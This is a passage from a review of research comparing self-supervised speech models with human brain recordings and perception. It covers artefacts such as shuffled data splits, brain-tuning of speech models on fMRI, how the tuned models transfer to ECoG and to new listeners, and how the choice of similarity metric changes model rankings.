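Size also doesn't explain the match by itself, because larger models usually learn better features and have wider layers, which give the regression more predictors. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, the variance that only speech models explain increases with model size, which suggests that large models learn something extra. For text models, *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that both size and context length raise the match with the brain. But size doesn't help on every test, since the larger versions of HuBERT do no better on the ABX task.

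### Scores that need no language

The most damaging explanation is that part of the match has nothing to do with language. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three sets of brain recordings from an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 models predicted brain responses best, and that models better at predicting the next word matched the brain better. They had assigned brain images to the training and test sets at random.

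Hadidi and colleagues reused the features of Feghhi and colleagues that encode only closeness in time. With shuffled splits, these features accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one set of recordings, over 50% in another and nearly all of it in the third. With splits made of unbroken blocks, the features predicted nothing, as expected, while GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity. But models that predict the next word no longer consistently beat models that fill in missing words from both sides, which removes one of the main arguments for the predictive account.

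Even with unbroken blocks, word rate and position in the text predicted brain activity about as well as trained text models did, and these two features fully accounted for the scores of untrained models.

Neuroscientists who use these methods accept the criticism of shuffled splits but dispute how much follows from it. In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the paper and called the methodological criticism correct. He also made several points in defence of the field:

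- Many groups already used unbroken blocks or a separate test story, including those of Huth, Hasson and King.
- Many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016.
- The recordings in the reanalysis came from only five to ten people each, and most of the material was short passages or single sentences. Longer stories may reveal more of what a model has learned.
- Studies with about 100 participants have also found that models better at predicting the next word match the brain better.

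The published paper says that many studies avoid these problems and that it is not criticizing the whole field. Nastase's last point suggests that prediction and brain scores may still be linked in text models, although Cheng and colleagues would attribute that link to better features.

Shuffled splits are a smaller problem for speech models, because Shimizu et al., Vaidya et al. and Antonello et al. all avoided them. Nastase also suspects that ECoG is less vulnerable to shuffled splits than fMRI, because the ECoG signal changes faster.

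Other artefacts do affect speech models. In the first minute or so of a scan, the signal in some voxels drifts up or down, and a model's features can indicate that the story has just begun, which helps predict the drift. Antonello and colleagues found that this could inflate scores by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory areas, and that it affected speech models and the early layers of text models most. To avoid this, they excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from the scores.

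Word rate matters more for speech models than for text models, because speech models get the timing of words from the sound. It is not an artefact in the same sense, since listeners' brains respond to how fast someone speaks. The syntactic features that Shimizu and colleagues used include a part of speech for every word, so summing the part-of-speech features gives the word count. Their results therefore account for word rate, and a small part of the match remains in the deeper layers. The phonetic features that explain much of the rest of the match describe categories that HuBERT and WavLM had to learn from sound without labels.

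## Does training a speech model on brain recordings make it more human-like?

The comparisons so far leave the speech model unchanged and fit a regression to predict brain activity from its layers. The regression can only reweight what a layer already contains, which in the smaller models is mostly the sound of speech and little of its meaning. Brain-tuning trains the model itself on brain recordings. Tuned models predict brain activity better than untuned ones, even in new listeners and with a different recording method. No published study appears to have tested whether tuning also brings models closer to human perception of speech sounds.

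### How brain-tuning works

Volunteers first listen to several hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. Researchers then continue training a pre-trained speech model on those recordings.

1. They pair each brain image with the speech that came before it. To allow for the slow blood response, a typical clip covers the last 10 seconds.
2. They run the clip through the model and average the vectors of its last layer over time, which gives 768 numbers.
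3. They add an output layer that predicts the activity of every voxel from those numbers.
4. They measure the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded image.
5. They adjust the weights of the output layer and the transformer slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for all the clips many times. The convolutional encoder stays fixed.

$$\hat{y}_t = W \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2$$

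Here $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the vectors for one clip, $W$ is the output layer, and $y_t$ is the recorded image. An ordinary encoding model minimises a similar error but can change only $W$, whereas brain-tuning also changes the vectors. Researchers then discard $W$ and compute a brain score in the usual way, by fitting a new ridge regression and testing it on a story not used in tuning.

### Gains in the language areas

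Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) were the first to train speech models on brain recordings, in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They used recordings of eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They tuned a separate copy of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder for each listener, using only voxels that responded reliably when a story was repeated. That left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person, mostly in the language areas beyond the auditory cortex.

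Tuning on brain recordings raised the brain scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT by about 30% in the language areas. It did not significantly raise Whisper's, and no model improved in the primary auditory cortex. Moussa and colleagues then repeated Oota and colleagues' feature-removal test. Removing information about the spectrum, short phone sequences and articulation reduced the match with the language areas less in the tuned models than in the untuned ones, so the tuned models' match depended less on sound alone.

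The tuned models also did better on tasks such as transcription, word recognition and interpreting spoken commands, but emotion recognition hardly changed. The added recordings amounted to less than 0.7% of the models' original training audio. Moussa and colleagues describe the improvement as better semantic understanding, but the largest gains were in detecting which phonemes a clip contained and distinguishing three types of sentence in a phonetics corpus. They associate these tasks with meaning because training on a text model's features also helps with them, yet neither task requires understanding the sentence. Whisper improved substantially on the tasks without a significantly better brain score, so better task performance is not evidence of a closer match with the brain.

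### Updating only a few weights

A speech model has about 90 million weights, and a few hours of noisy fMRI are little data for adjusting them all. Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 768 × 4 and $A$ is 4 × 768, so the correction has 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. The researchers corrected three matrices in each of WavLM's first nine transformer layers, for a total of about 166,000 correction weights. They predicted the voxels from the ninth layer. The output layer added another 8.5 to 9.9 million weights.

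This restricted update raised the brain score about as much as updating every weight. Scores were more stable during training but took more passes through the data to reach the same level. A later study by Moussa and Toneva found that ranks above 8 did not help and that updating the whole model needed more data to match the restricted update.

The gain averaged 12.5% across three listeners and the whole cortex, but scores in the early auditory areas fell. Vattikonda and colleagues suspected that this was because the auditory cortex supplied so few of the voxels, at most 2,700 of 81,000 to 95,000. When they tuned on the auditory cortex alone, the gain there rose from 4% to 5.5%, while the gain elsewhere fell from 13% to 11%. So what a model learns from the brain depends partly on which voxels the researchers include.

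Probes showed a similar trade-off. Tuning on the whole cortex strengthened information about word meaning and weakened acoustic information in the later layers, whereas tuning on the auditory cortex made the middle layers more acoustic. Cheng and colleagues found that tuning the same WavLM model on fMRI increased both its intrinsic dimension and its semantic content. This supports their view that a model matches the brain better when its features are richer, although they caution that the experiment does not fully establish causation.

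### Early and late layers

In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (June 2025) tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on brain recordings from the same eight listeners and examined the layers separately. They used 25 stories for tuning and held out two.

| | Untuned models | Brain-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Language areas | Upper-middle layers match best, and the last layers do about as well as the first | The match mostly rises towards the last layers |
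| Primary auditory cortex | Middle layers match best, with early layers close behind | Similar, but the upper-middle and late layers match less well |
| Acoustic features (MFCCs) | Early and middle layers best | Early and middle layers best |
| Phonemes and sentence type | Upper-middle layers best | Late layers best |
| Single words | No clear change from tuning | No clear change from tuning |

Moussa and Toneva interpret the new order, from sound in the early layers to meaning in the late ones, as closer to the order of processing in the brain. However, the training method partly explains this order. The error signal enters at the last layer and comes mostly from voxels in the language areas, so training directly optimizes the last layer to predict those areas. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts, without any brain data, also keeps linguistic information strong up to the last layer. The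 new order is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned something specific to the brain.

### New listeners

A model tuned on one person might learn that person's peculiarities. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (October 2025), Moussa and Toneva tuned one model on three people together, with about 16 hours of recordings from each, and held out the other five. They mapped all the brains onto a common surface so that one output layer could work for everyone. For each stretch of audio, they updated the model on each listener's response in turn, which worked better than averaging the responses.

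A regression on the jointly tuned model needed only about a fifth of a new listener's recordings to equal the untuned model's best score. For these five people, that is a little over an hour of scanning instead of about six. A model tuned on a single person needed about twice as many recordings as the jointly tuned one. With all the data, the jointly tuned model scored up to 50% higher than the untuned one. The advantage of joint tuning for new listeners appeared only with more than about six hours of tuning stories. Tuning also improved predictions for 16 people from the Narratives collection, who had heard a different story in a different laboratory.

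In *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* (Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues, 2025), models tuned on one person's brain data often did better than a model tuned on several people's data at once, according to a later study that adopted individual tuning for this reason.

The reported gains differ so much partly because the studies measure different things.

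| | Recordings for tuning | What the score covers | Gain over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | 6.4 hours from each listener, tuned separately | Language areas, all layers averaged | About 30% |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | 18 to 20 hours from each listener, tuned separately | Whole cortex, ninth layer | 12.5% |
| Moussa and Toneva, October 2025 | About 16 hours from each of three listeners, tuned together | Language areas, upper-middle layers averaged | Up to 50% |

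Averaging over all layers favours tuning, because the untuned models match the language areas poorly in their last layers and tuning improves those layers most. The 12.5% figure is more conservative because it compares the tuned model with the untuned model's best layer.

The largest test on new listeners so far comes from *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026), a system that feeds a brain-tuned wav2vec 2.0 into a small transformer that predicts activity in 30 brain regions. It was trained on brain recordings from six people who watched the sitcom *Friends*, and it predicted the average responses of groups totaling 324 other people who listened to stories, without using any recordings from them. Freezing wav2vec 2.0 and training only the rest lowered the system's score to about 60% of its full value, while replacing wav2vec 2.0 with the larger WavLM made almost no difference.

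An average response is easier to predict than one person's because it is less noisy. Activity at neighbouring points on the cortex also tends to rise and fall together, so a model can score well by predicting smooth regional activity. Moussa and Toneva found gains beyond this effect but still list it as a limitation.

### What the controls rule out

A tuned model has been trained for longer and on more audio than an untuned one, so its better score might have nothing to do with the brain recordings. To test this, the researchers kept the stories the same and changed what the model had to predict.

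| Training target | Effect on the brain score | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The stories' own hidden frames, as in pre-training | About the same as the untuned model | Hearing the stories is enough |
| fMRI blocks matched to the wrong audio | Much worse than the untuned model | Any fMRI-like target is enough |
| Features of Whisper's medium-sized version | Worse than the untuned model | Any rich speech features are enough |
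| Features of a Llama text model | Better than the untuned model, but not as good as brain-tuning | Information about words and meaning is enough |

The first three controls are fairly conclusive about the source of the gain, which appears only when the recordings match the audio. Mismatched fMRI is a harsh control because the model learns false relations between sound and brain activity. It shows that correct pairing matters, but not what the model learns from it.

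The strongest alternative to tuning on brain recordings is tuning on a text model's features. In *BrainWavLM*, tuning on the features of LLaMA 33B raised the brain score by 11.1%, compared with 12.5% for tuning on fMRI. But the fMRI figure comes from the listener whose recordings were used for tuning. When Vattikonda and colleagues tested a tuned model on the other two people, the average gain was between 7.7% and 10.6%, depending on whose recordings they had used. For a new listener, tuning on one other person's fMRI was therefore no better than tuning on a text model. Moussa and Toneva found that text-model tuning always scored below brain-tuning, but their comparison also comes from the listeners whose recordings they had used for tuning.

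On practical tasks, wav2vec 2.0 tuned on Llama 2 did at least as well as the brain-tuned version. It was slightly better at detecting phonemes and sentence types, the two tasks where brain-tuning helps most. A speech model may thus learn much the same things from brain recordings as from text, but without needing transcripts.

The benefit for practical tasks may also be narrow. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, tuned an audio-video model on recordings from the superior temporal sulcus of six people who watched *Friends*. The model got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with all the *Friends* clips removed, but not at recognising emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos. Further training on the episodes without brain data did not improve the match with the brain.

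### From slow images to fast electrodes

If researchers tune and test a model on fMRI, its score can improve because it has learned properties of fMRI itself. For example, its features might follow the slow drift at the start of a scan, or emphasise the information that remains after the slow blood response blurs the signal. Testing on a new listener in the same kind of scanner does not rule this out, because the same distortions affect everyone's images. ECoG does not depend on blood flow, so features that only describe blood flow or the scanner should not help to predict it.

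Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, tuned WavLM on fMRI recordings from three people, froze it, and fitted new regressions to the podcast ECoG recordings that Shimizu and colleagues had used. The ECoG recordings came from different people listening to different audio. The tuned models predicted them better than the untuned model did in the auditory cortex, the language areas and the prefrontal cortex.

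The fMRI took one image every two seconds, so it could not capture changes faster than 0.25 cycles per second. The tuned models still improved predictions above that limit, reducing the power of the prediction error by 0.60%, compared with 1.16% below it. These gains were small but statistically reliable at every frequency. Tuning on half as many images, one every four seconds, worked just as well. Vaidya and colleagues attribute this to noise in fMRI, whose usable signal lies mostly below 0.1 cycles per second, so the discarded detail was mostly noise.

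The gains also grew with the amount of fMRI data. As the number of tuning stories increased, predictions improved for 176 of the 219 electrodes that the untuned model already predicted reasonably well. Similarly, in vision, *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* found that tuning an image-recognition network on fMRI also made it match EEG from other people better.

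The ECoG result makes it unlikely that brain-tuning only adapts a model to the scanner. It doesn't show whether brain recordings provide information that text cannot, because Vaidya and colleagues leave tuning on phonemes or text-model features to future work. A WavLM tuned on LLaMA features might predict the electrode responses just as well. The ECoG gains were largest in the auditory cortex, where tuning on the whole cortex had helped fMRI predictions least, and the reason for this difference is unclear.

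### Do tuned models judge speech sounds more like listeners?

No published study appears to have compared a brain-tuned speech model with listeners' phonetic judgements. The nearest results are the phoneme probes, which improved after tuning, and a test of word similarity by Moussa and colleagues. For about 2,000 words, they measured how far the model's representation of each word was from those of similar-sounding words, such as "divine" and "divide", and those of words with related meanings, such as "divine" and "god". Untuned models place similar-sounding words much closer together than words with related meanings. Tuning narrowed this difference in the late layers.

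Neither result predicts what would happen in an ABX test, which uses a layer's distances as they are. If tuning moves words with similar meanings closer together, the late layers might even become worse at reflecting which sounds people confuse. But training on phoneme labels made models agree better with listeners on contrasts, and brain-tuning might do the same if it sharpens phoneme categories. The recordings offer little direct help with this, since fMRI can hardly resolve single phones.

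The test would be easy to run, since Perceptimatic includes both the sounds and people's answers, and Moussa and Toneva have released their jointly tuned models. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) describes a similar comparison between people and untuned speech models for stress, which distinguishes the noun "permit" from the verb. For pairs of English words that differ only in stress, the error rates of people and models correlated at 0.94.

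A fair test would score the untuned model, the brain-tuned model and a model tuned on text-model features on the same triplets, and compare the order of difficulty across contrasts as well as accuracy. Testing for a native language effect would also require models tuned on the brain recordings of people with different native languages. The speech studies above used English stories, so they cannot show whether tuning on a French listener's recordings would make a model discriminate speech sounds like a French listener.

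## What does agreement with perception or the brain establish?

Papers on speech models often move from good predictions of human data to claims about how people process speech. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) reports that the intermediate layers of large speech models predict cortical responses best, and concludes that such models capture stages "aligned with the neural computations underlying human speech perception". That conclusion assumes that a model that predicts human data well also works the way people do.

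### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write the argument out in three lines:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with them.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes the first premise. Researchers do have reason to believe the reverse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. But inferring from this and an observed correlation that the model does what people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

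Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with the same face, one with clockwork inside and the other with a chip. Each predicts the other's reading at every minute of the day, yet nobody could learn how the clockwork turns by opening the digital clock. More readings would not help, because the clocks agree on all of them. Telling the mechanisms apart requires a situation where they should behave differently. If the clockwork clock has a pendulum, weaker gravity will slow it by roughly ten seconds a day for every kilometre it is carried up a mountain, but will not slow the digital clock.

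They also point out that researchers apply the first premise in only one direction. If it were true, a model that plainly does not do what people do could not correlate with human data. Some image networks label a panda as a gibbon after pixel changes that people cannot see, and researchers usually conclude that such a network needs different training, not that the premise is wrong. Likewise, researchers still cite Whisper's brain scores even though it fails on noise that people can hardly hear.

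Guest and Martin do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and a good prediction can make a shared mechanism more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends on how often models with a different mechanism would predict equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives a network a 10% chance of sharing the human mechanism, and that a network sharing it has a 90% chance of a high score. If 60% of networks that work differently would also score high, a high score raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 10% to only 14%. If 5% of them would, the probability rises to 67%. Much of the dispute about these models is over how many networks that work differently would also score high.

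### What a benchmark score leaves untested

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that models with little resemblance to human vision can score well because of how researchers test them. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, the stimuli differ in many ways at once and the model gets a single score for its overall predictions. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as replacing photographs with line drawings, and check whether the model's answers change as people's do.

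Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, produces scores of this kind. One of its datasets comes from monkeys that viewed objects systematically varied in size, position and orientation. The ranking averages over all three, so a model's score does not show how the model handles any one of them. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the principle behind this objection, that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false.

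Bowers and colleagues describe a simulation in which a high score was misleading. Researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, at a position that indicated the object's category, and a network learned to rely on the patch. They used RSA to compare the network with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. When they placed the patches so that categories with similar neural responses had patches close together, the network's score approached that of networks trained on natural photographs. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested which visual features produce good Brain-Score predictions and concluded that these predictions are a poor measure of alignment.

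Audiobooks and podcasts have similar problems, because stressed syllables tend to be both longer and louder, and new sentences often follow pauses.

Prediction benchmarks also exclude theories that cannot process raw stimuli. Massaro and Cohen's equation for /l/ and /r/ explains why the boundary between them moves after /t/ and /s/, and why ambiguous sounds shift most. But researchers have to supply its values for each sound, so it cannot be used to predict brain responses to a story. An untrained network can be used this way, even though it does not explain why the boundary moves.

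Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, answer that a model should both predict and explain, and that neural networks often overcome their limitations quickly. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply that they never asked anyone to abandon neural networks. They want researchers to test the networks against controlled experiments and to stop dismissing theories that cannot process photographs. For speech, it is hard to judge how much newer models have improved, because most detailed listening tests used models from 2021 or earlier.

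### Changing one thing at a time

Bowers and colleagues object to benchmarks partly because the models differ in architecture, training data and objective all at once. Some speech and hearing studies avoid this. Millet and colleagues kept the wav2vec 2.0 architecture and changed only the training audio or the labels. Tuckute and colleagues trained two architectures on several tasks, and on speech with and without background noise. Pepino and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in training audio, size or training target.

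These comparisons can refute a hypothesis, for example that retraining a model on its own labels, which improves HuBERT's representations, also brings the model closer to the brain. Pepino and colleagues tested this kind of refinement in two other self-supervised models, EnCodecMAE and BEATs, and found no significant change in how well they predicted fMRI responses. With RSA, one large version's match got worse. Millet and colleagues' results count against the idea that the match depends on learning without labels, since training on phoneme labels gave nearly the same scores.

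Bowers and colleagues object that even this kind of comparison does not show which property of the stimuli produces the predictions. If training in noise raises a network's score, the network may have become better at separating voices or just less sensitive to quiet sounds. To tell which, researchers also have to vary the stimuli.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema varied both the preceding consonant and the training audio in their /l/–/r/ experiment, so they could attribute the bias to what the network had learned from speech. Controlled experiments also found the most specific disagreements between models and people, on Hindi consonants, Mandarin tones and speech with inserted silences. Studies with natural stories mostly reported agreement. Bowers and colleagues describe the same pattern in vision research.

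A model that predicts brain responses can also be useful when its mechanisms differ from the brain's. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that an accurate model could guide brain–machine interfaces by specifying which pattern of stimulation would make a person hear a particular sound. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) argue for a looser standard for models that serve as tools and a stricter one for models of how the brain computes. But even a tool has to work beyond the material researchers used to fit it. Electrical stimulation may produce patterns of activity that no story does, so a model that predicts responses to stories through a shortcut could fail when used to guide stimulation.

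*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that researchers need not choose between prediction and mechanism. It bases the mapping from a model to a brain on the mappings needed between animals of the same species. With simulated networks, mice and people, this method gave accurate predictions and separated different brain areas. It also identified details of mechanism, such as the form of the nonlinear responses in visual areas. But *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* reports a case in which the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. For speech models, the mapping is usually a ridge regression with hundreds of free weights, and researchers could check whether that is more flexible than the mapping between two listeners.

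### Different models, similar scores

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with fMRI from ten people who watched three-second clips. They counted a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. In most brain regions, several models were equivalent despite differences in architecture, training data and objective. With regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brain responses did.

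*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should be as similar to a brain as brains are to one another. This standard is less informative when very different models all meet it, because meeting it then does not show which of them works like a brain.

To separate such models, Höfling and colleagues also required them to reproduce the relations between brain regions. They measured how closely a region in one person's brain matches every region in another person's, which gives a profile for that region. A model layer that resembles the region should have the same profile. For example, if one person's primary visual cortex closely matches another's secondary visual cortex but hardly matches their face area, a layer proposed as a model of primary visual cortex should show the same pattern. The profiles were stable across people, but even the top-ranked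 models often failed to reproduce them. In speech research, the same test could show whether a layer that matches Heschl's gyrus also matches the superior temporal gyrus as closely as Heschl's gyrus does.

Very different models may also score alike because they have learned the same thing. Pepino and colleagues suggest that systems converge as they get better at many tasks. If so, the benchmark score would be evidence about what a brain area represents, but not about the steps that produce that representation.

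### English speech models and squirrel monkeys

Recordings from animals without language can help test whether a match with the brain has to involve language. Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, recorded from the auditory cortex of three squirrel monkeys that heard 499 English sentences and 303 monkey calls. They used six speech recognisers, all trained on human speech, to predict the responses.

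| Network | Main type of layer | Input | Better than the acoustic baseline on monkey calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2letter | Convolutional | Waveform | Yes |
| speech2text | Transformer | Spectrogram | Hardly |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on transcripts | Transformer | Waveform | Hardly |
| DeepSpeech 2 | Recurrent | Spectrogram | Yes |
| Whisper tiny | Transformer | Spectrogram | Yes |
| Whisper base | Transformer | Spectrogram | Yes |

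Each electrode channel recorded spikes from about one to five neurons. Ahmed and colleagues counted the spikes in 50-millisecond windows and fitted a regression from each layer to predict the counts, using 250 milliseconds of the layer's activity for each prediction. They tested the predictions on ten sentences that the monkeys heard eleven times each and eleven calls heard fifteen times each. The main analysis kept only the channels that responded reliably, 404 of 1,718 for speech and 489 for calls.

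For the English sentences, predictions from the best layers correlated with the typical channel's responses at about 0.6 after correction for noise. The middle layers of all six networks predicted the responses better than a baseline regression on the sound spectrum. In a further test with 20-millisecond windows, the predictions kept improving as the researchers included faster changes in the network's activity, up to the limit of the network's sampling rate. The match therefore extends to changes too fast for fMRI to resolve.

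Trained networks predicted better than untrained ones in almost every layer. The gap was large for the two networks that take the raw waveform as input and much smaller for those that take a spectrogram. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a network with small random weights passes its input on almost unchanged. An untrained network given a good spectrogram will therefore predict about as well as the spectrogram itself.

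This explanation affects how to read two of the earlier controls. Millet and colleagues found that an untrained wav2vec 2.0 predicted fMRI responses better than a spectrogram did, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, that spectrogram lacked the usual logarithm of the sound energy, which makes it a much weaker predictor. Tuckute and colleagues made their untrained networks by shuffling trained weights, which are large, so these networks can lose information that randomly initialised ones would keep. Comparing a trained network with a shuffled one can therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

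The monkeys do not understand English, so the match cannot depend on their recognising phonemes or words. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the networks learn features more complex than a spectrogram but general enough to serve for many sounds. Three other results agree with this:

- The networks that transcribed speech most accurately did not predict the monkeys' responses best.
- The predictions got worse in the deepest layers, which specialise in letters or pieces of words.
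- When the researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 on internet videos with many kinds of sound, without any transcripts, most of that decline disappeared, although its best layer predicted no better.

The monkey study gives a kind of baseline. If a model predicts responses in a person's auditory cortex about as well as in a monkey's, its score is weak evidence that it processes language as people do. The study does not show that speech models match the human brain only through general hearing, since human speech areas may respond to linguistic information that the monkeys' auditory cortex lacks. Li and colleagues looked for an effect of language by pairing English and Mandarin models with speakers of each language, a comparison with no equivalent in monkeys.

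### When the measure changes the ranking

A model's rank can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models that accept audio with EEG from people who listened to natural speech. These models are not self-supervised speech encoders, but researchers also apply the same measures to such encoders. The table shows scores for four of the models on recordings of 49 people who heard the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

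| Model | RSA with Spearman correlation | Rank out of 12 | Linear CKA | Rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.203 | 1 | 0.201 | 9 |
| Granite Speech | 0.195 | 2 | 0.223 | 6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.185 | 4 | 0.179 | 12 |
| Ultravox, 8 billion parameters | 0.138 | 12 | 0.281 | 1 |

The model that ranks best by CKA ranks worst by RSA, and across all 12 models the two rankings correlate at −0.60. Part of this disagreement may arise because Yang and colleagues resampled the EEG to match each model's audio token rate, which may differ between models.

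Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that the two become formally equivalent if RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. The version of RSA that Yang and colleagues used also considers only the order of the distances, whereas CKA uses their sizes. Such technical choices can therefore be enough to reverse a ranking.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which responses vary most. Suppose that a brain area's responses vary in two independent directions, with 90% of the variance in one and 10% in the other, and that a model reproduces the larger one exactly and misses the smaller one. Its linear CKA is

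$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.99$$

Another measure, angular Procrustes, rotates the model's responses until they fit the brain's as closely as possible and then measures the remaining angle. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gives

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.80$$

If the smaller direction distinguishes /l/ from /r/, the model has lost the contrast altogether and still scores 0.99 on CKA.

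In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that data can score as highly similar to brain recordings while lacking some of the information in them. They adjusted random numbers step by step until their similarity to recordings from monkeys was close to 1, then tested whether a classifier could read from these numbers what the monkey had been seeing or doing. Some of this information could be missing when similarity was measured with CKA or with regression without a penalty. Regularised regression with held-out data could also give misleading scores.

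The meaning of a score also depends on the measure and the data. Cloos and colleagues scored data against one set of recordings with six measures, and the score at which the data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 could be good on one dataset, but a good score on another had to exceed 0.8. Bowers and colleagues found a similar problem with Brain-Score. Two of its benchmarks for the same visual area correlated at only 0.42 across models, and one network ranked in the top ten on one but outside the top 110 on the other.

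The measures sometimes agree. Pepino and colleagues found that regression and RSA gave highly correlated scores for their 36 audio models, and that both gave similar results in two groups of listeners. Their models differed widely in quality, which makes it easier for two measures to rank them in the same order. But for vision models, *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) reports that one measure, based on which parts of an image matter to people and models, did not correlate significantly with any of the others.

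Regression is also limited because it works in only one direction, as The Transmitter explains. It can ignore most of a layer's numbers, so a network's activity may predict brain recordings well even though the recordings predict little of the network's activity. Fitting the regression in both directions would show how much of the layer has no counterpart in the recordings, although some of this mismatch may be due only to noise in the recordings.

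Two speech results described earlier follow the same pattern. The models predicted how hard single recordings were for listeners but ranked phone contrasts worse than MFCCs did. Auditory networks' accuracy in predicting fMRI responses was unrelated to whether people could recognise the networks' metamers.

### Speech models as linguistic theories

Some linguists want to use speech models for more than prediction. In *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, de Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) respond to an article that recommended text-based language models to linguists. They argue that text models solve a different problem from the one listeners face, because text already divides speech into words and letters and leaves out most of the intonation. For example, spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same. Intonation can show whether "Do you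 like coffee or tea?" expects a yes or no or a choice between the two, but this difference is lost in writing.

Their main theoretical claim is that models can learn linguistic structure from speech alone, without the ready-made symbolic categories that earlier neural network models relied on. This claim avoids Guest and Martin's objection because it concerns only what learning a pattern requires, not how children learn it.

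De Heer Kloots and colleagues also suggest that hearing in general helps prepare people for speech. They cite Orhan and colleagues, whose networks detected repeating patterns only after training on sounds other than speech, and Poli and colleagues, whose networks behaved more like infants on /r/ and /l/ after training on environmental sounds. The second result is mixed, because those networks also became less specialised in their native language.

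One objection is that neural networks can fit almost any result. Guest and Martin quote Massaro, who wrote in 1988 that a single network model could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. If so, a match between such a model and people would not be evidence for any one of those processes. The objection applies less to a pre-trained speech model with fixed weights, which can fail a test and often has. But researchers make the model flexible again if they respond to a failure by trying another layer, adding fine-tuning or fitting a probe. In a commentary that Bowers and colleagues quote, Bever and colleagues go further and expect neural networks to remain "largely useless" for psychological research on language.

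De Heer Kloots and colleagues acknowledge that current models lack connections that work in both directions, which may matter to linguistic theory because people use the same knowledge to speak and to listen. Small networks with such connections reproduce some facts about how languages arrange their sounds, such as the tendency of vowels to spread apart over time. So far, they have done this only on toy problems, not on a whole language.

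### What would strengthen the evidence

Researchers could make a positive result more informative by preregistering their predictions, which means publishing the model, layer, measure and expected result before collecting the data. The result then can't come from choosing the best of twelve layers afterwards.

Researchers can design stimuli on which rival models disagree. If two models give the same answer on 900 of 1,000 ABX trials, a random sample of 100 trials will include only about ten that help distinguish them. If the test included only trials on which the models differ, every answer would help.

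Finally, researchers can intervene on the model. Pouw and colleagues, for example, replaced a speech recogniser's activity during one sound, and its transcription changed. If removing voicing information from a layer lowers the layer's match with a brain area, researchers learn more than they did from the original score, but they still need controlled stimuli to find out whether the brain area uses that information.

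| Kind of study | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ABX trials | The layer keeps apart sounds that listeners can distinguish | Whether the same contrasts are hard for both | Trials on which two models give opposite answers |
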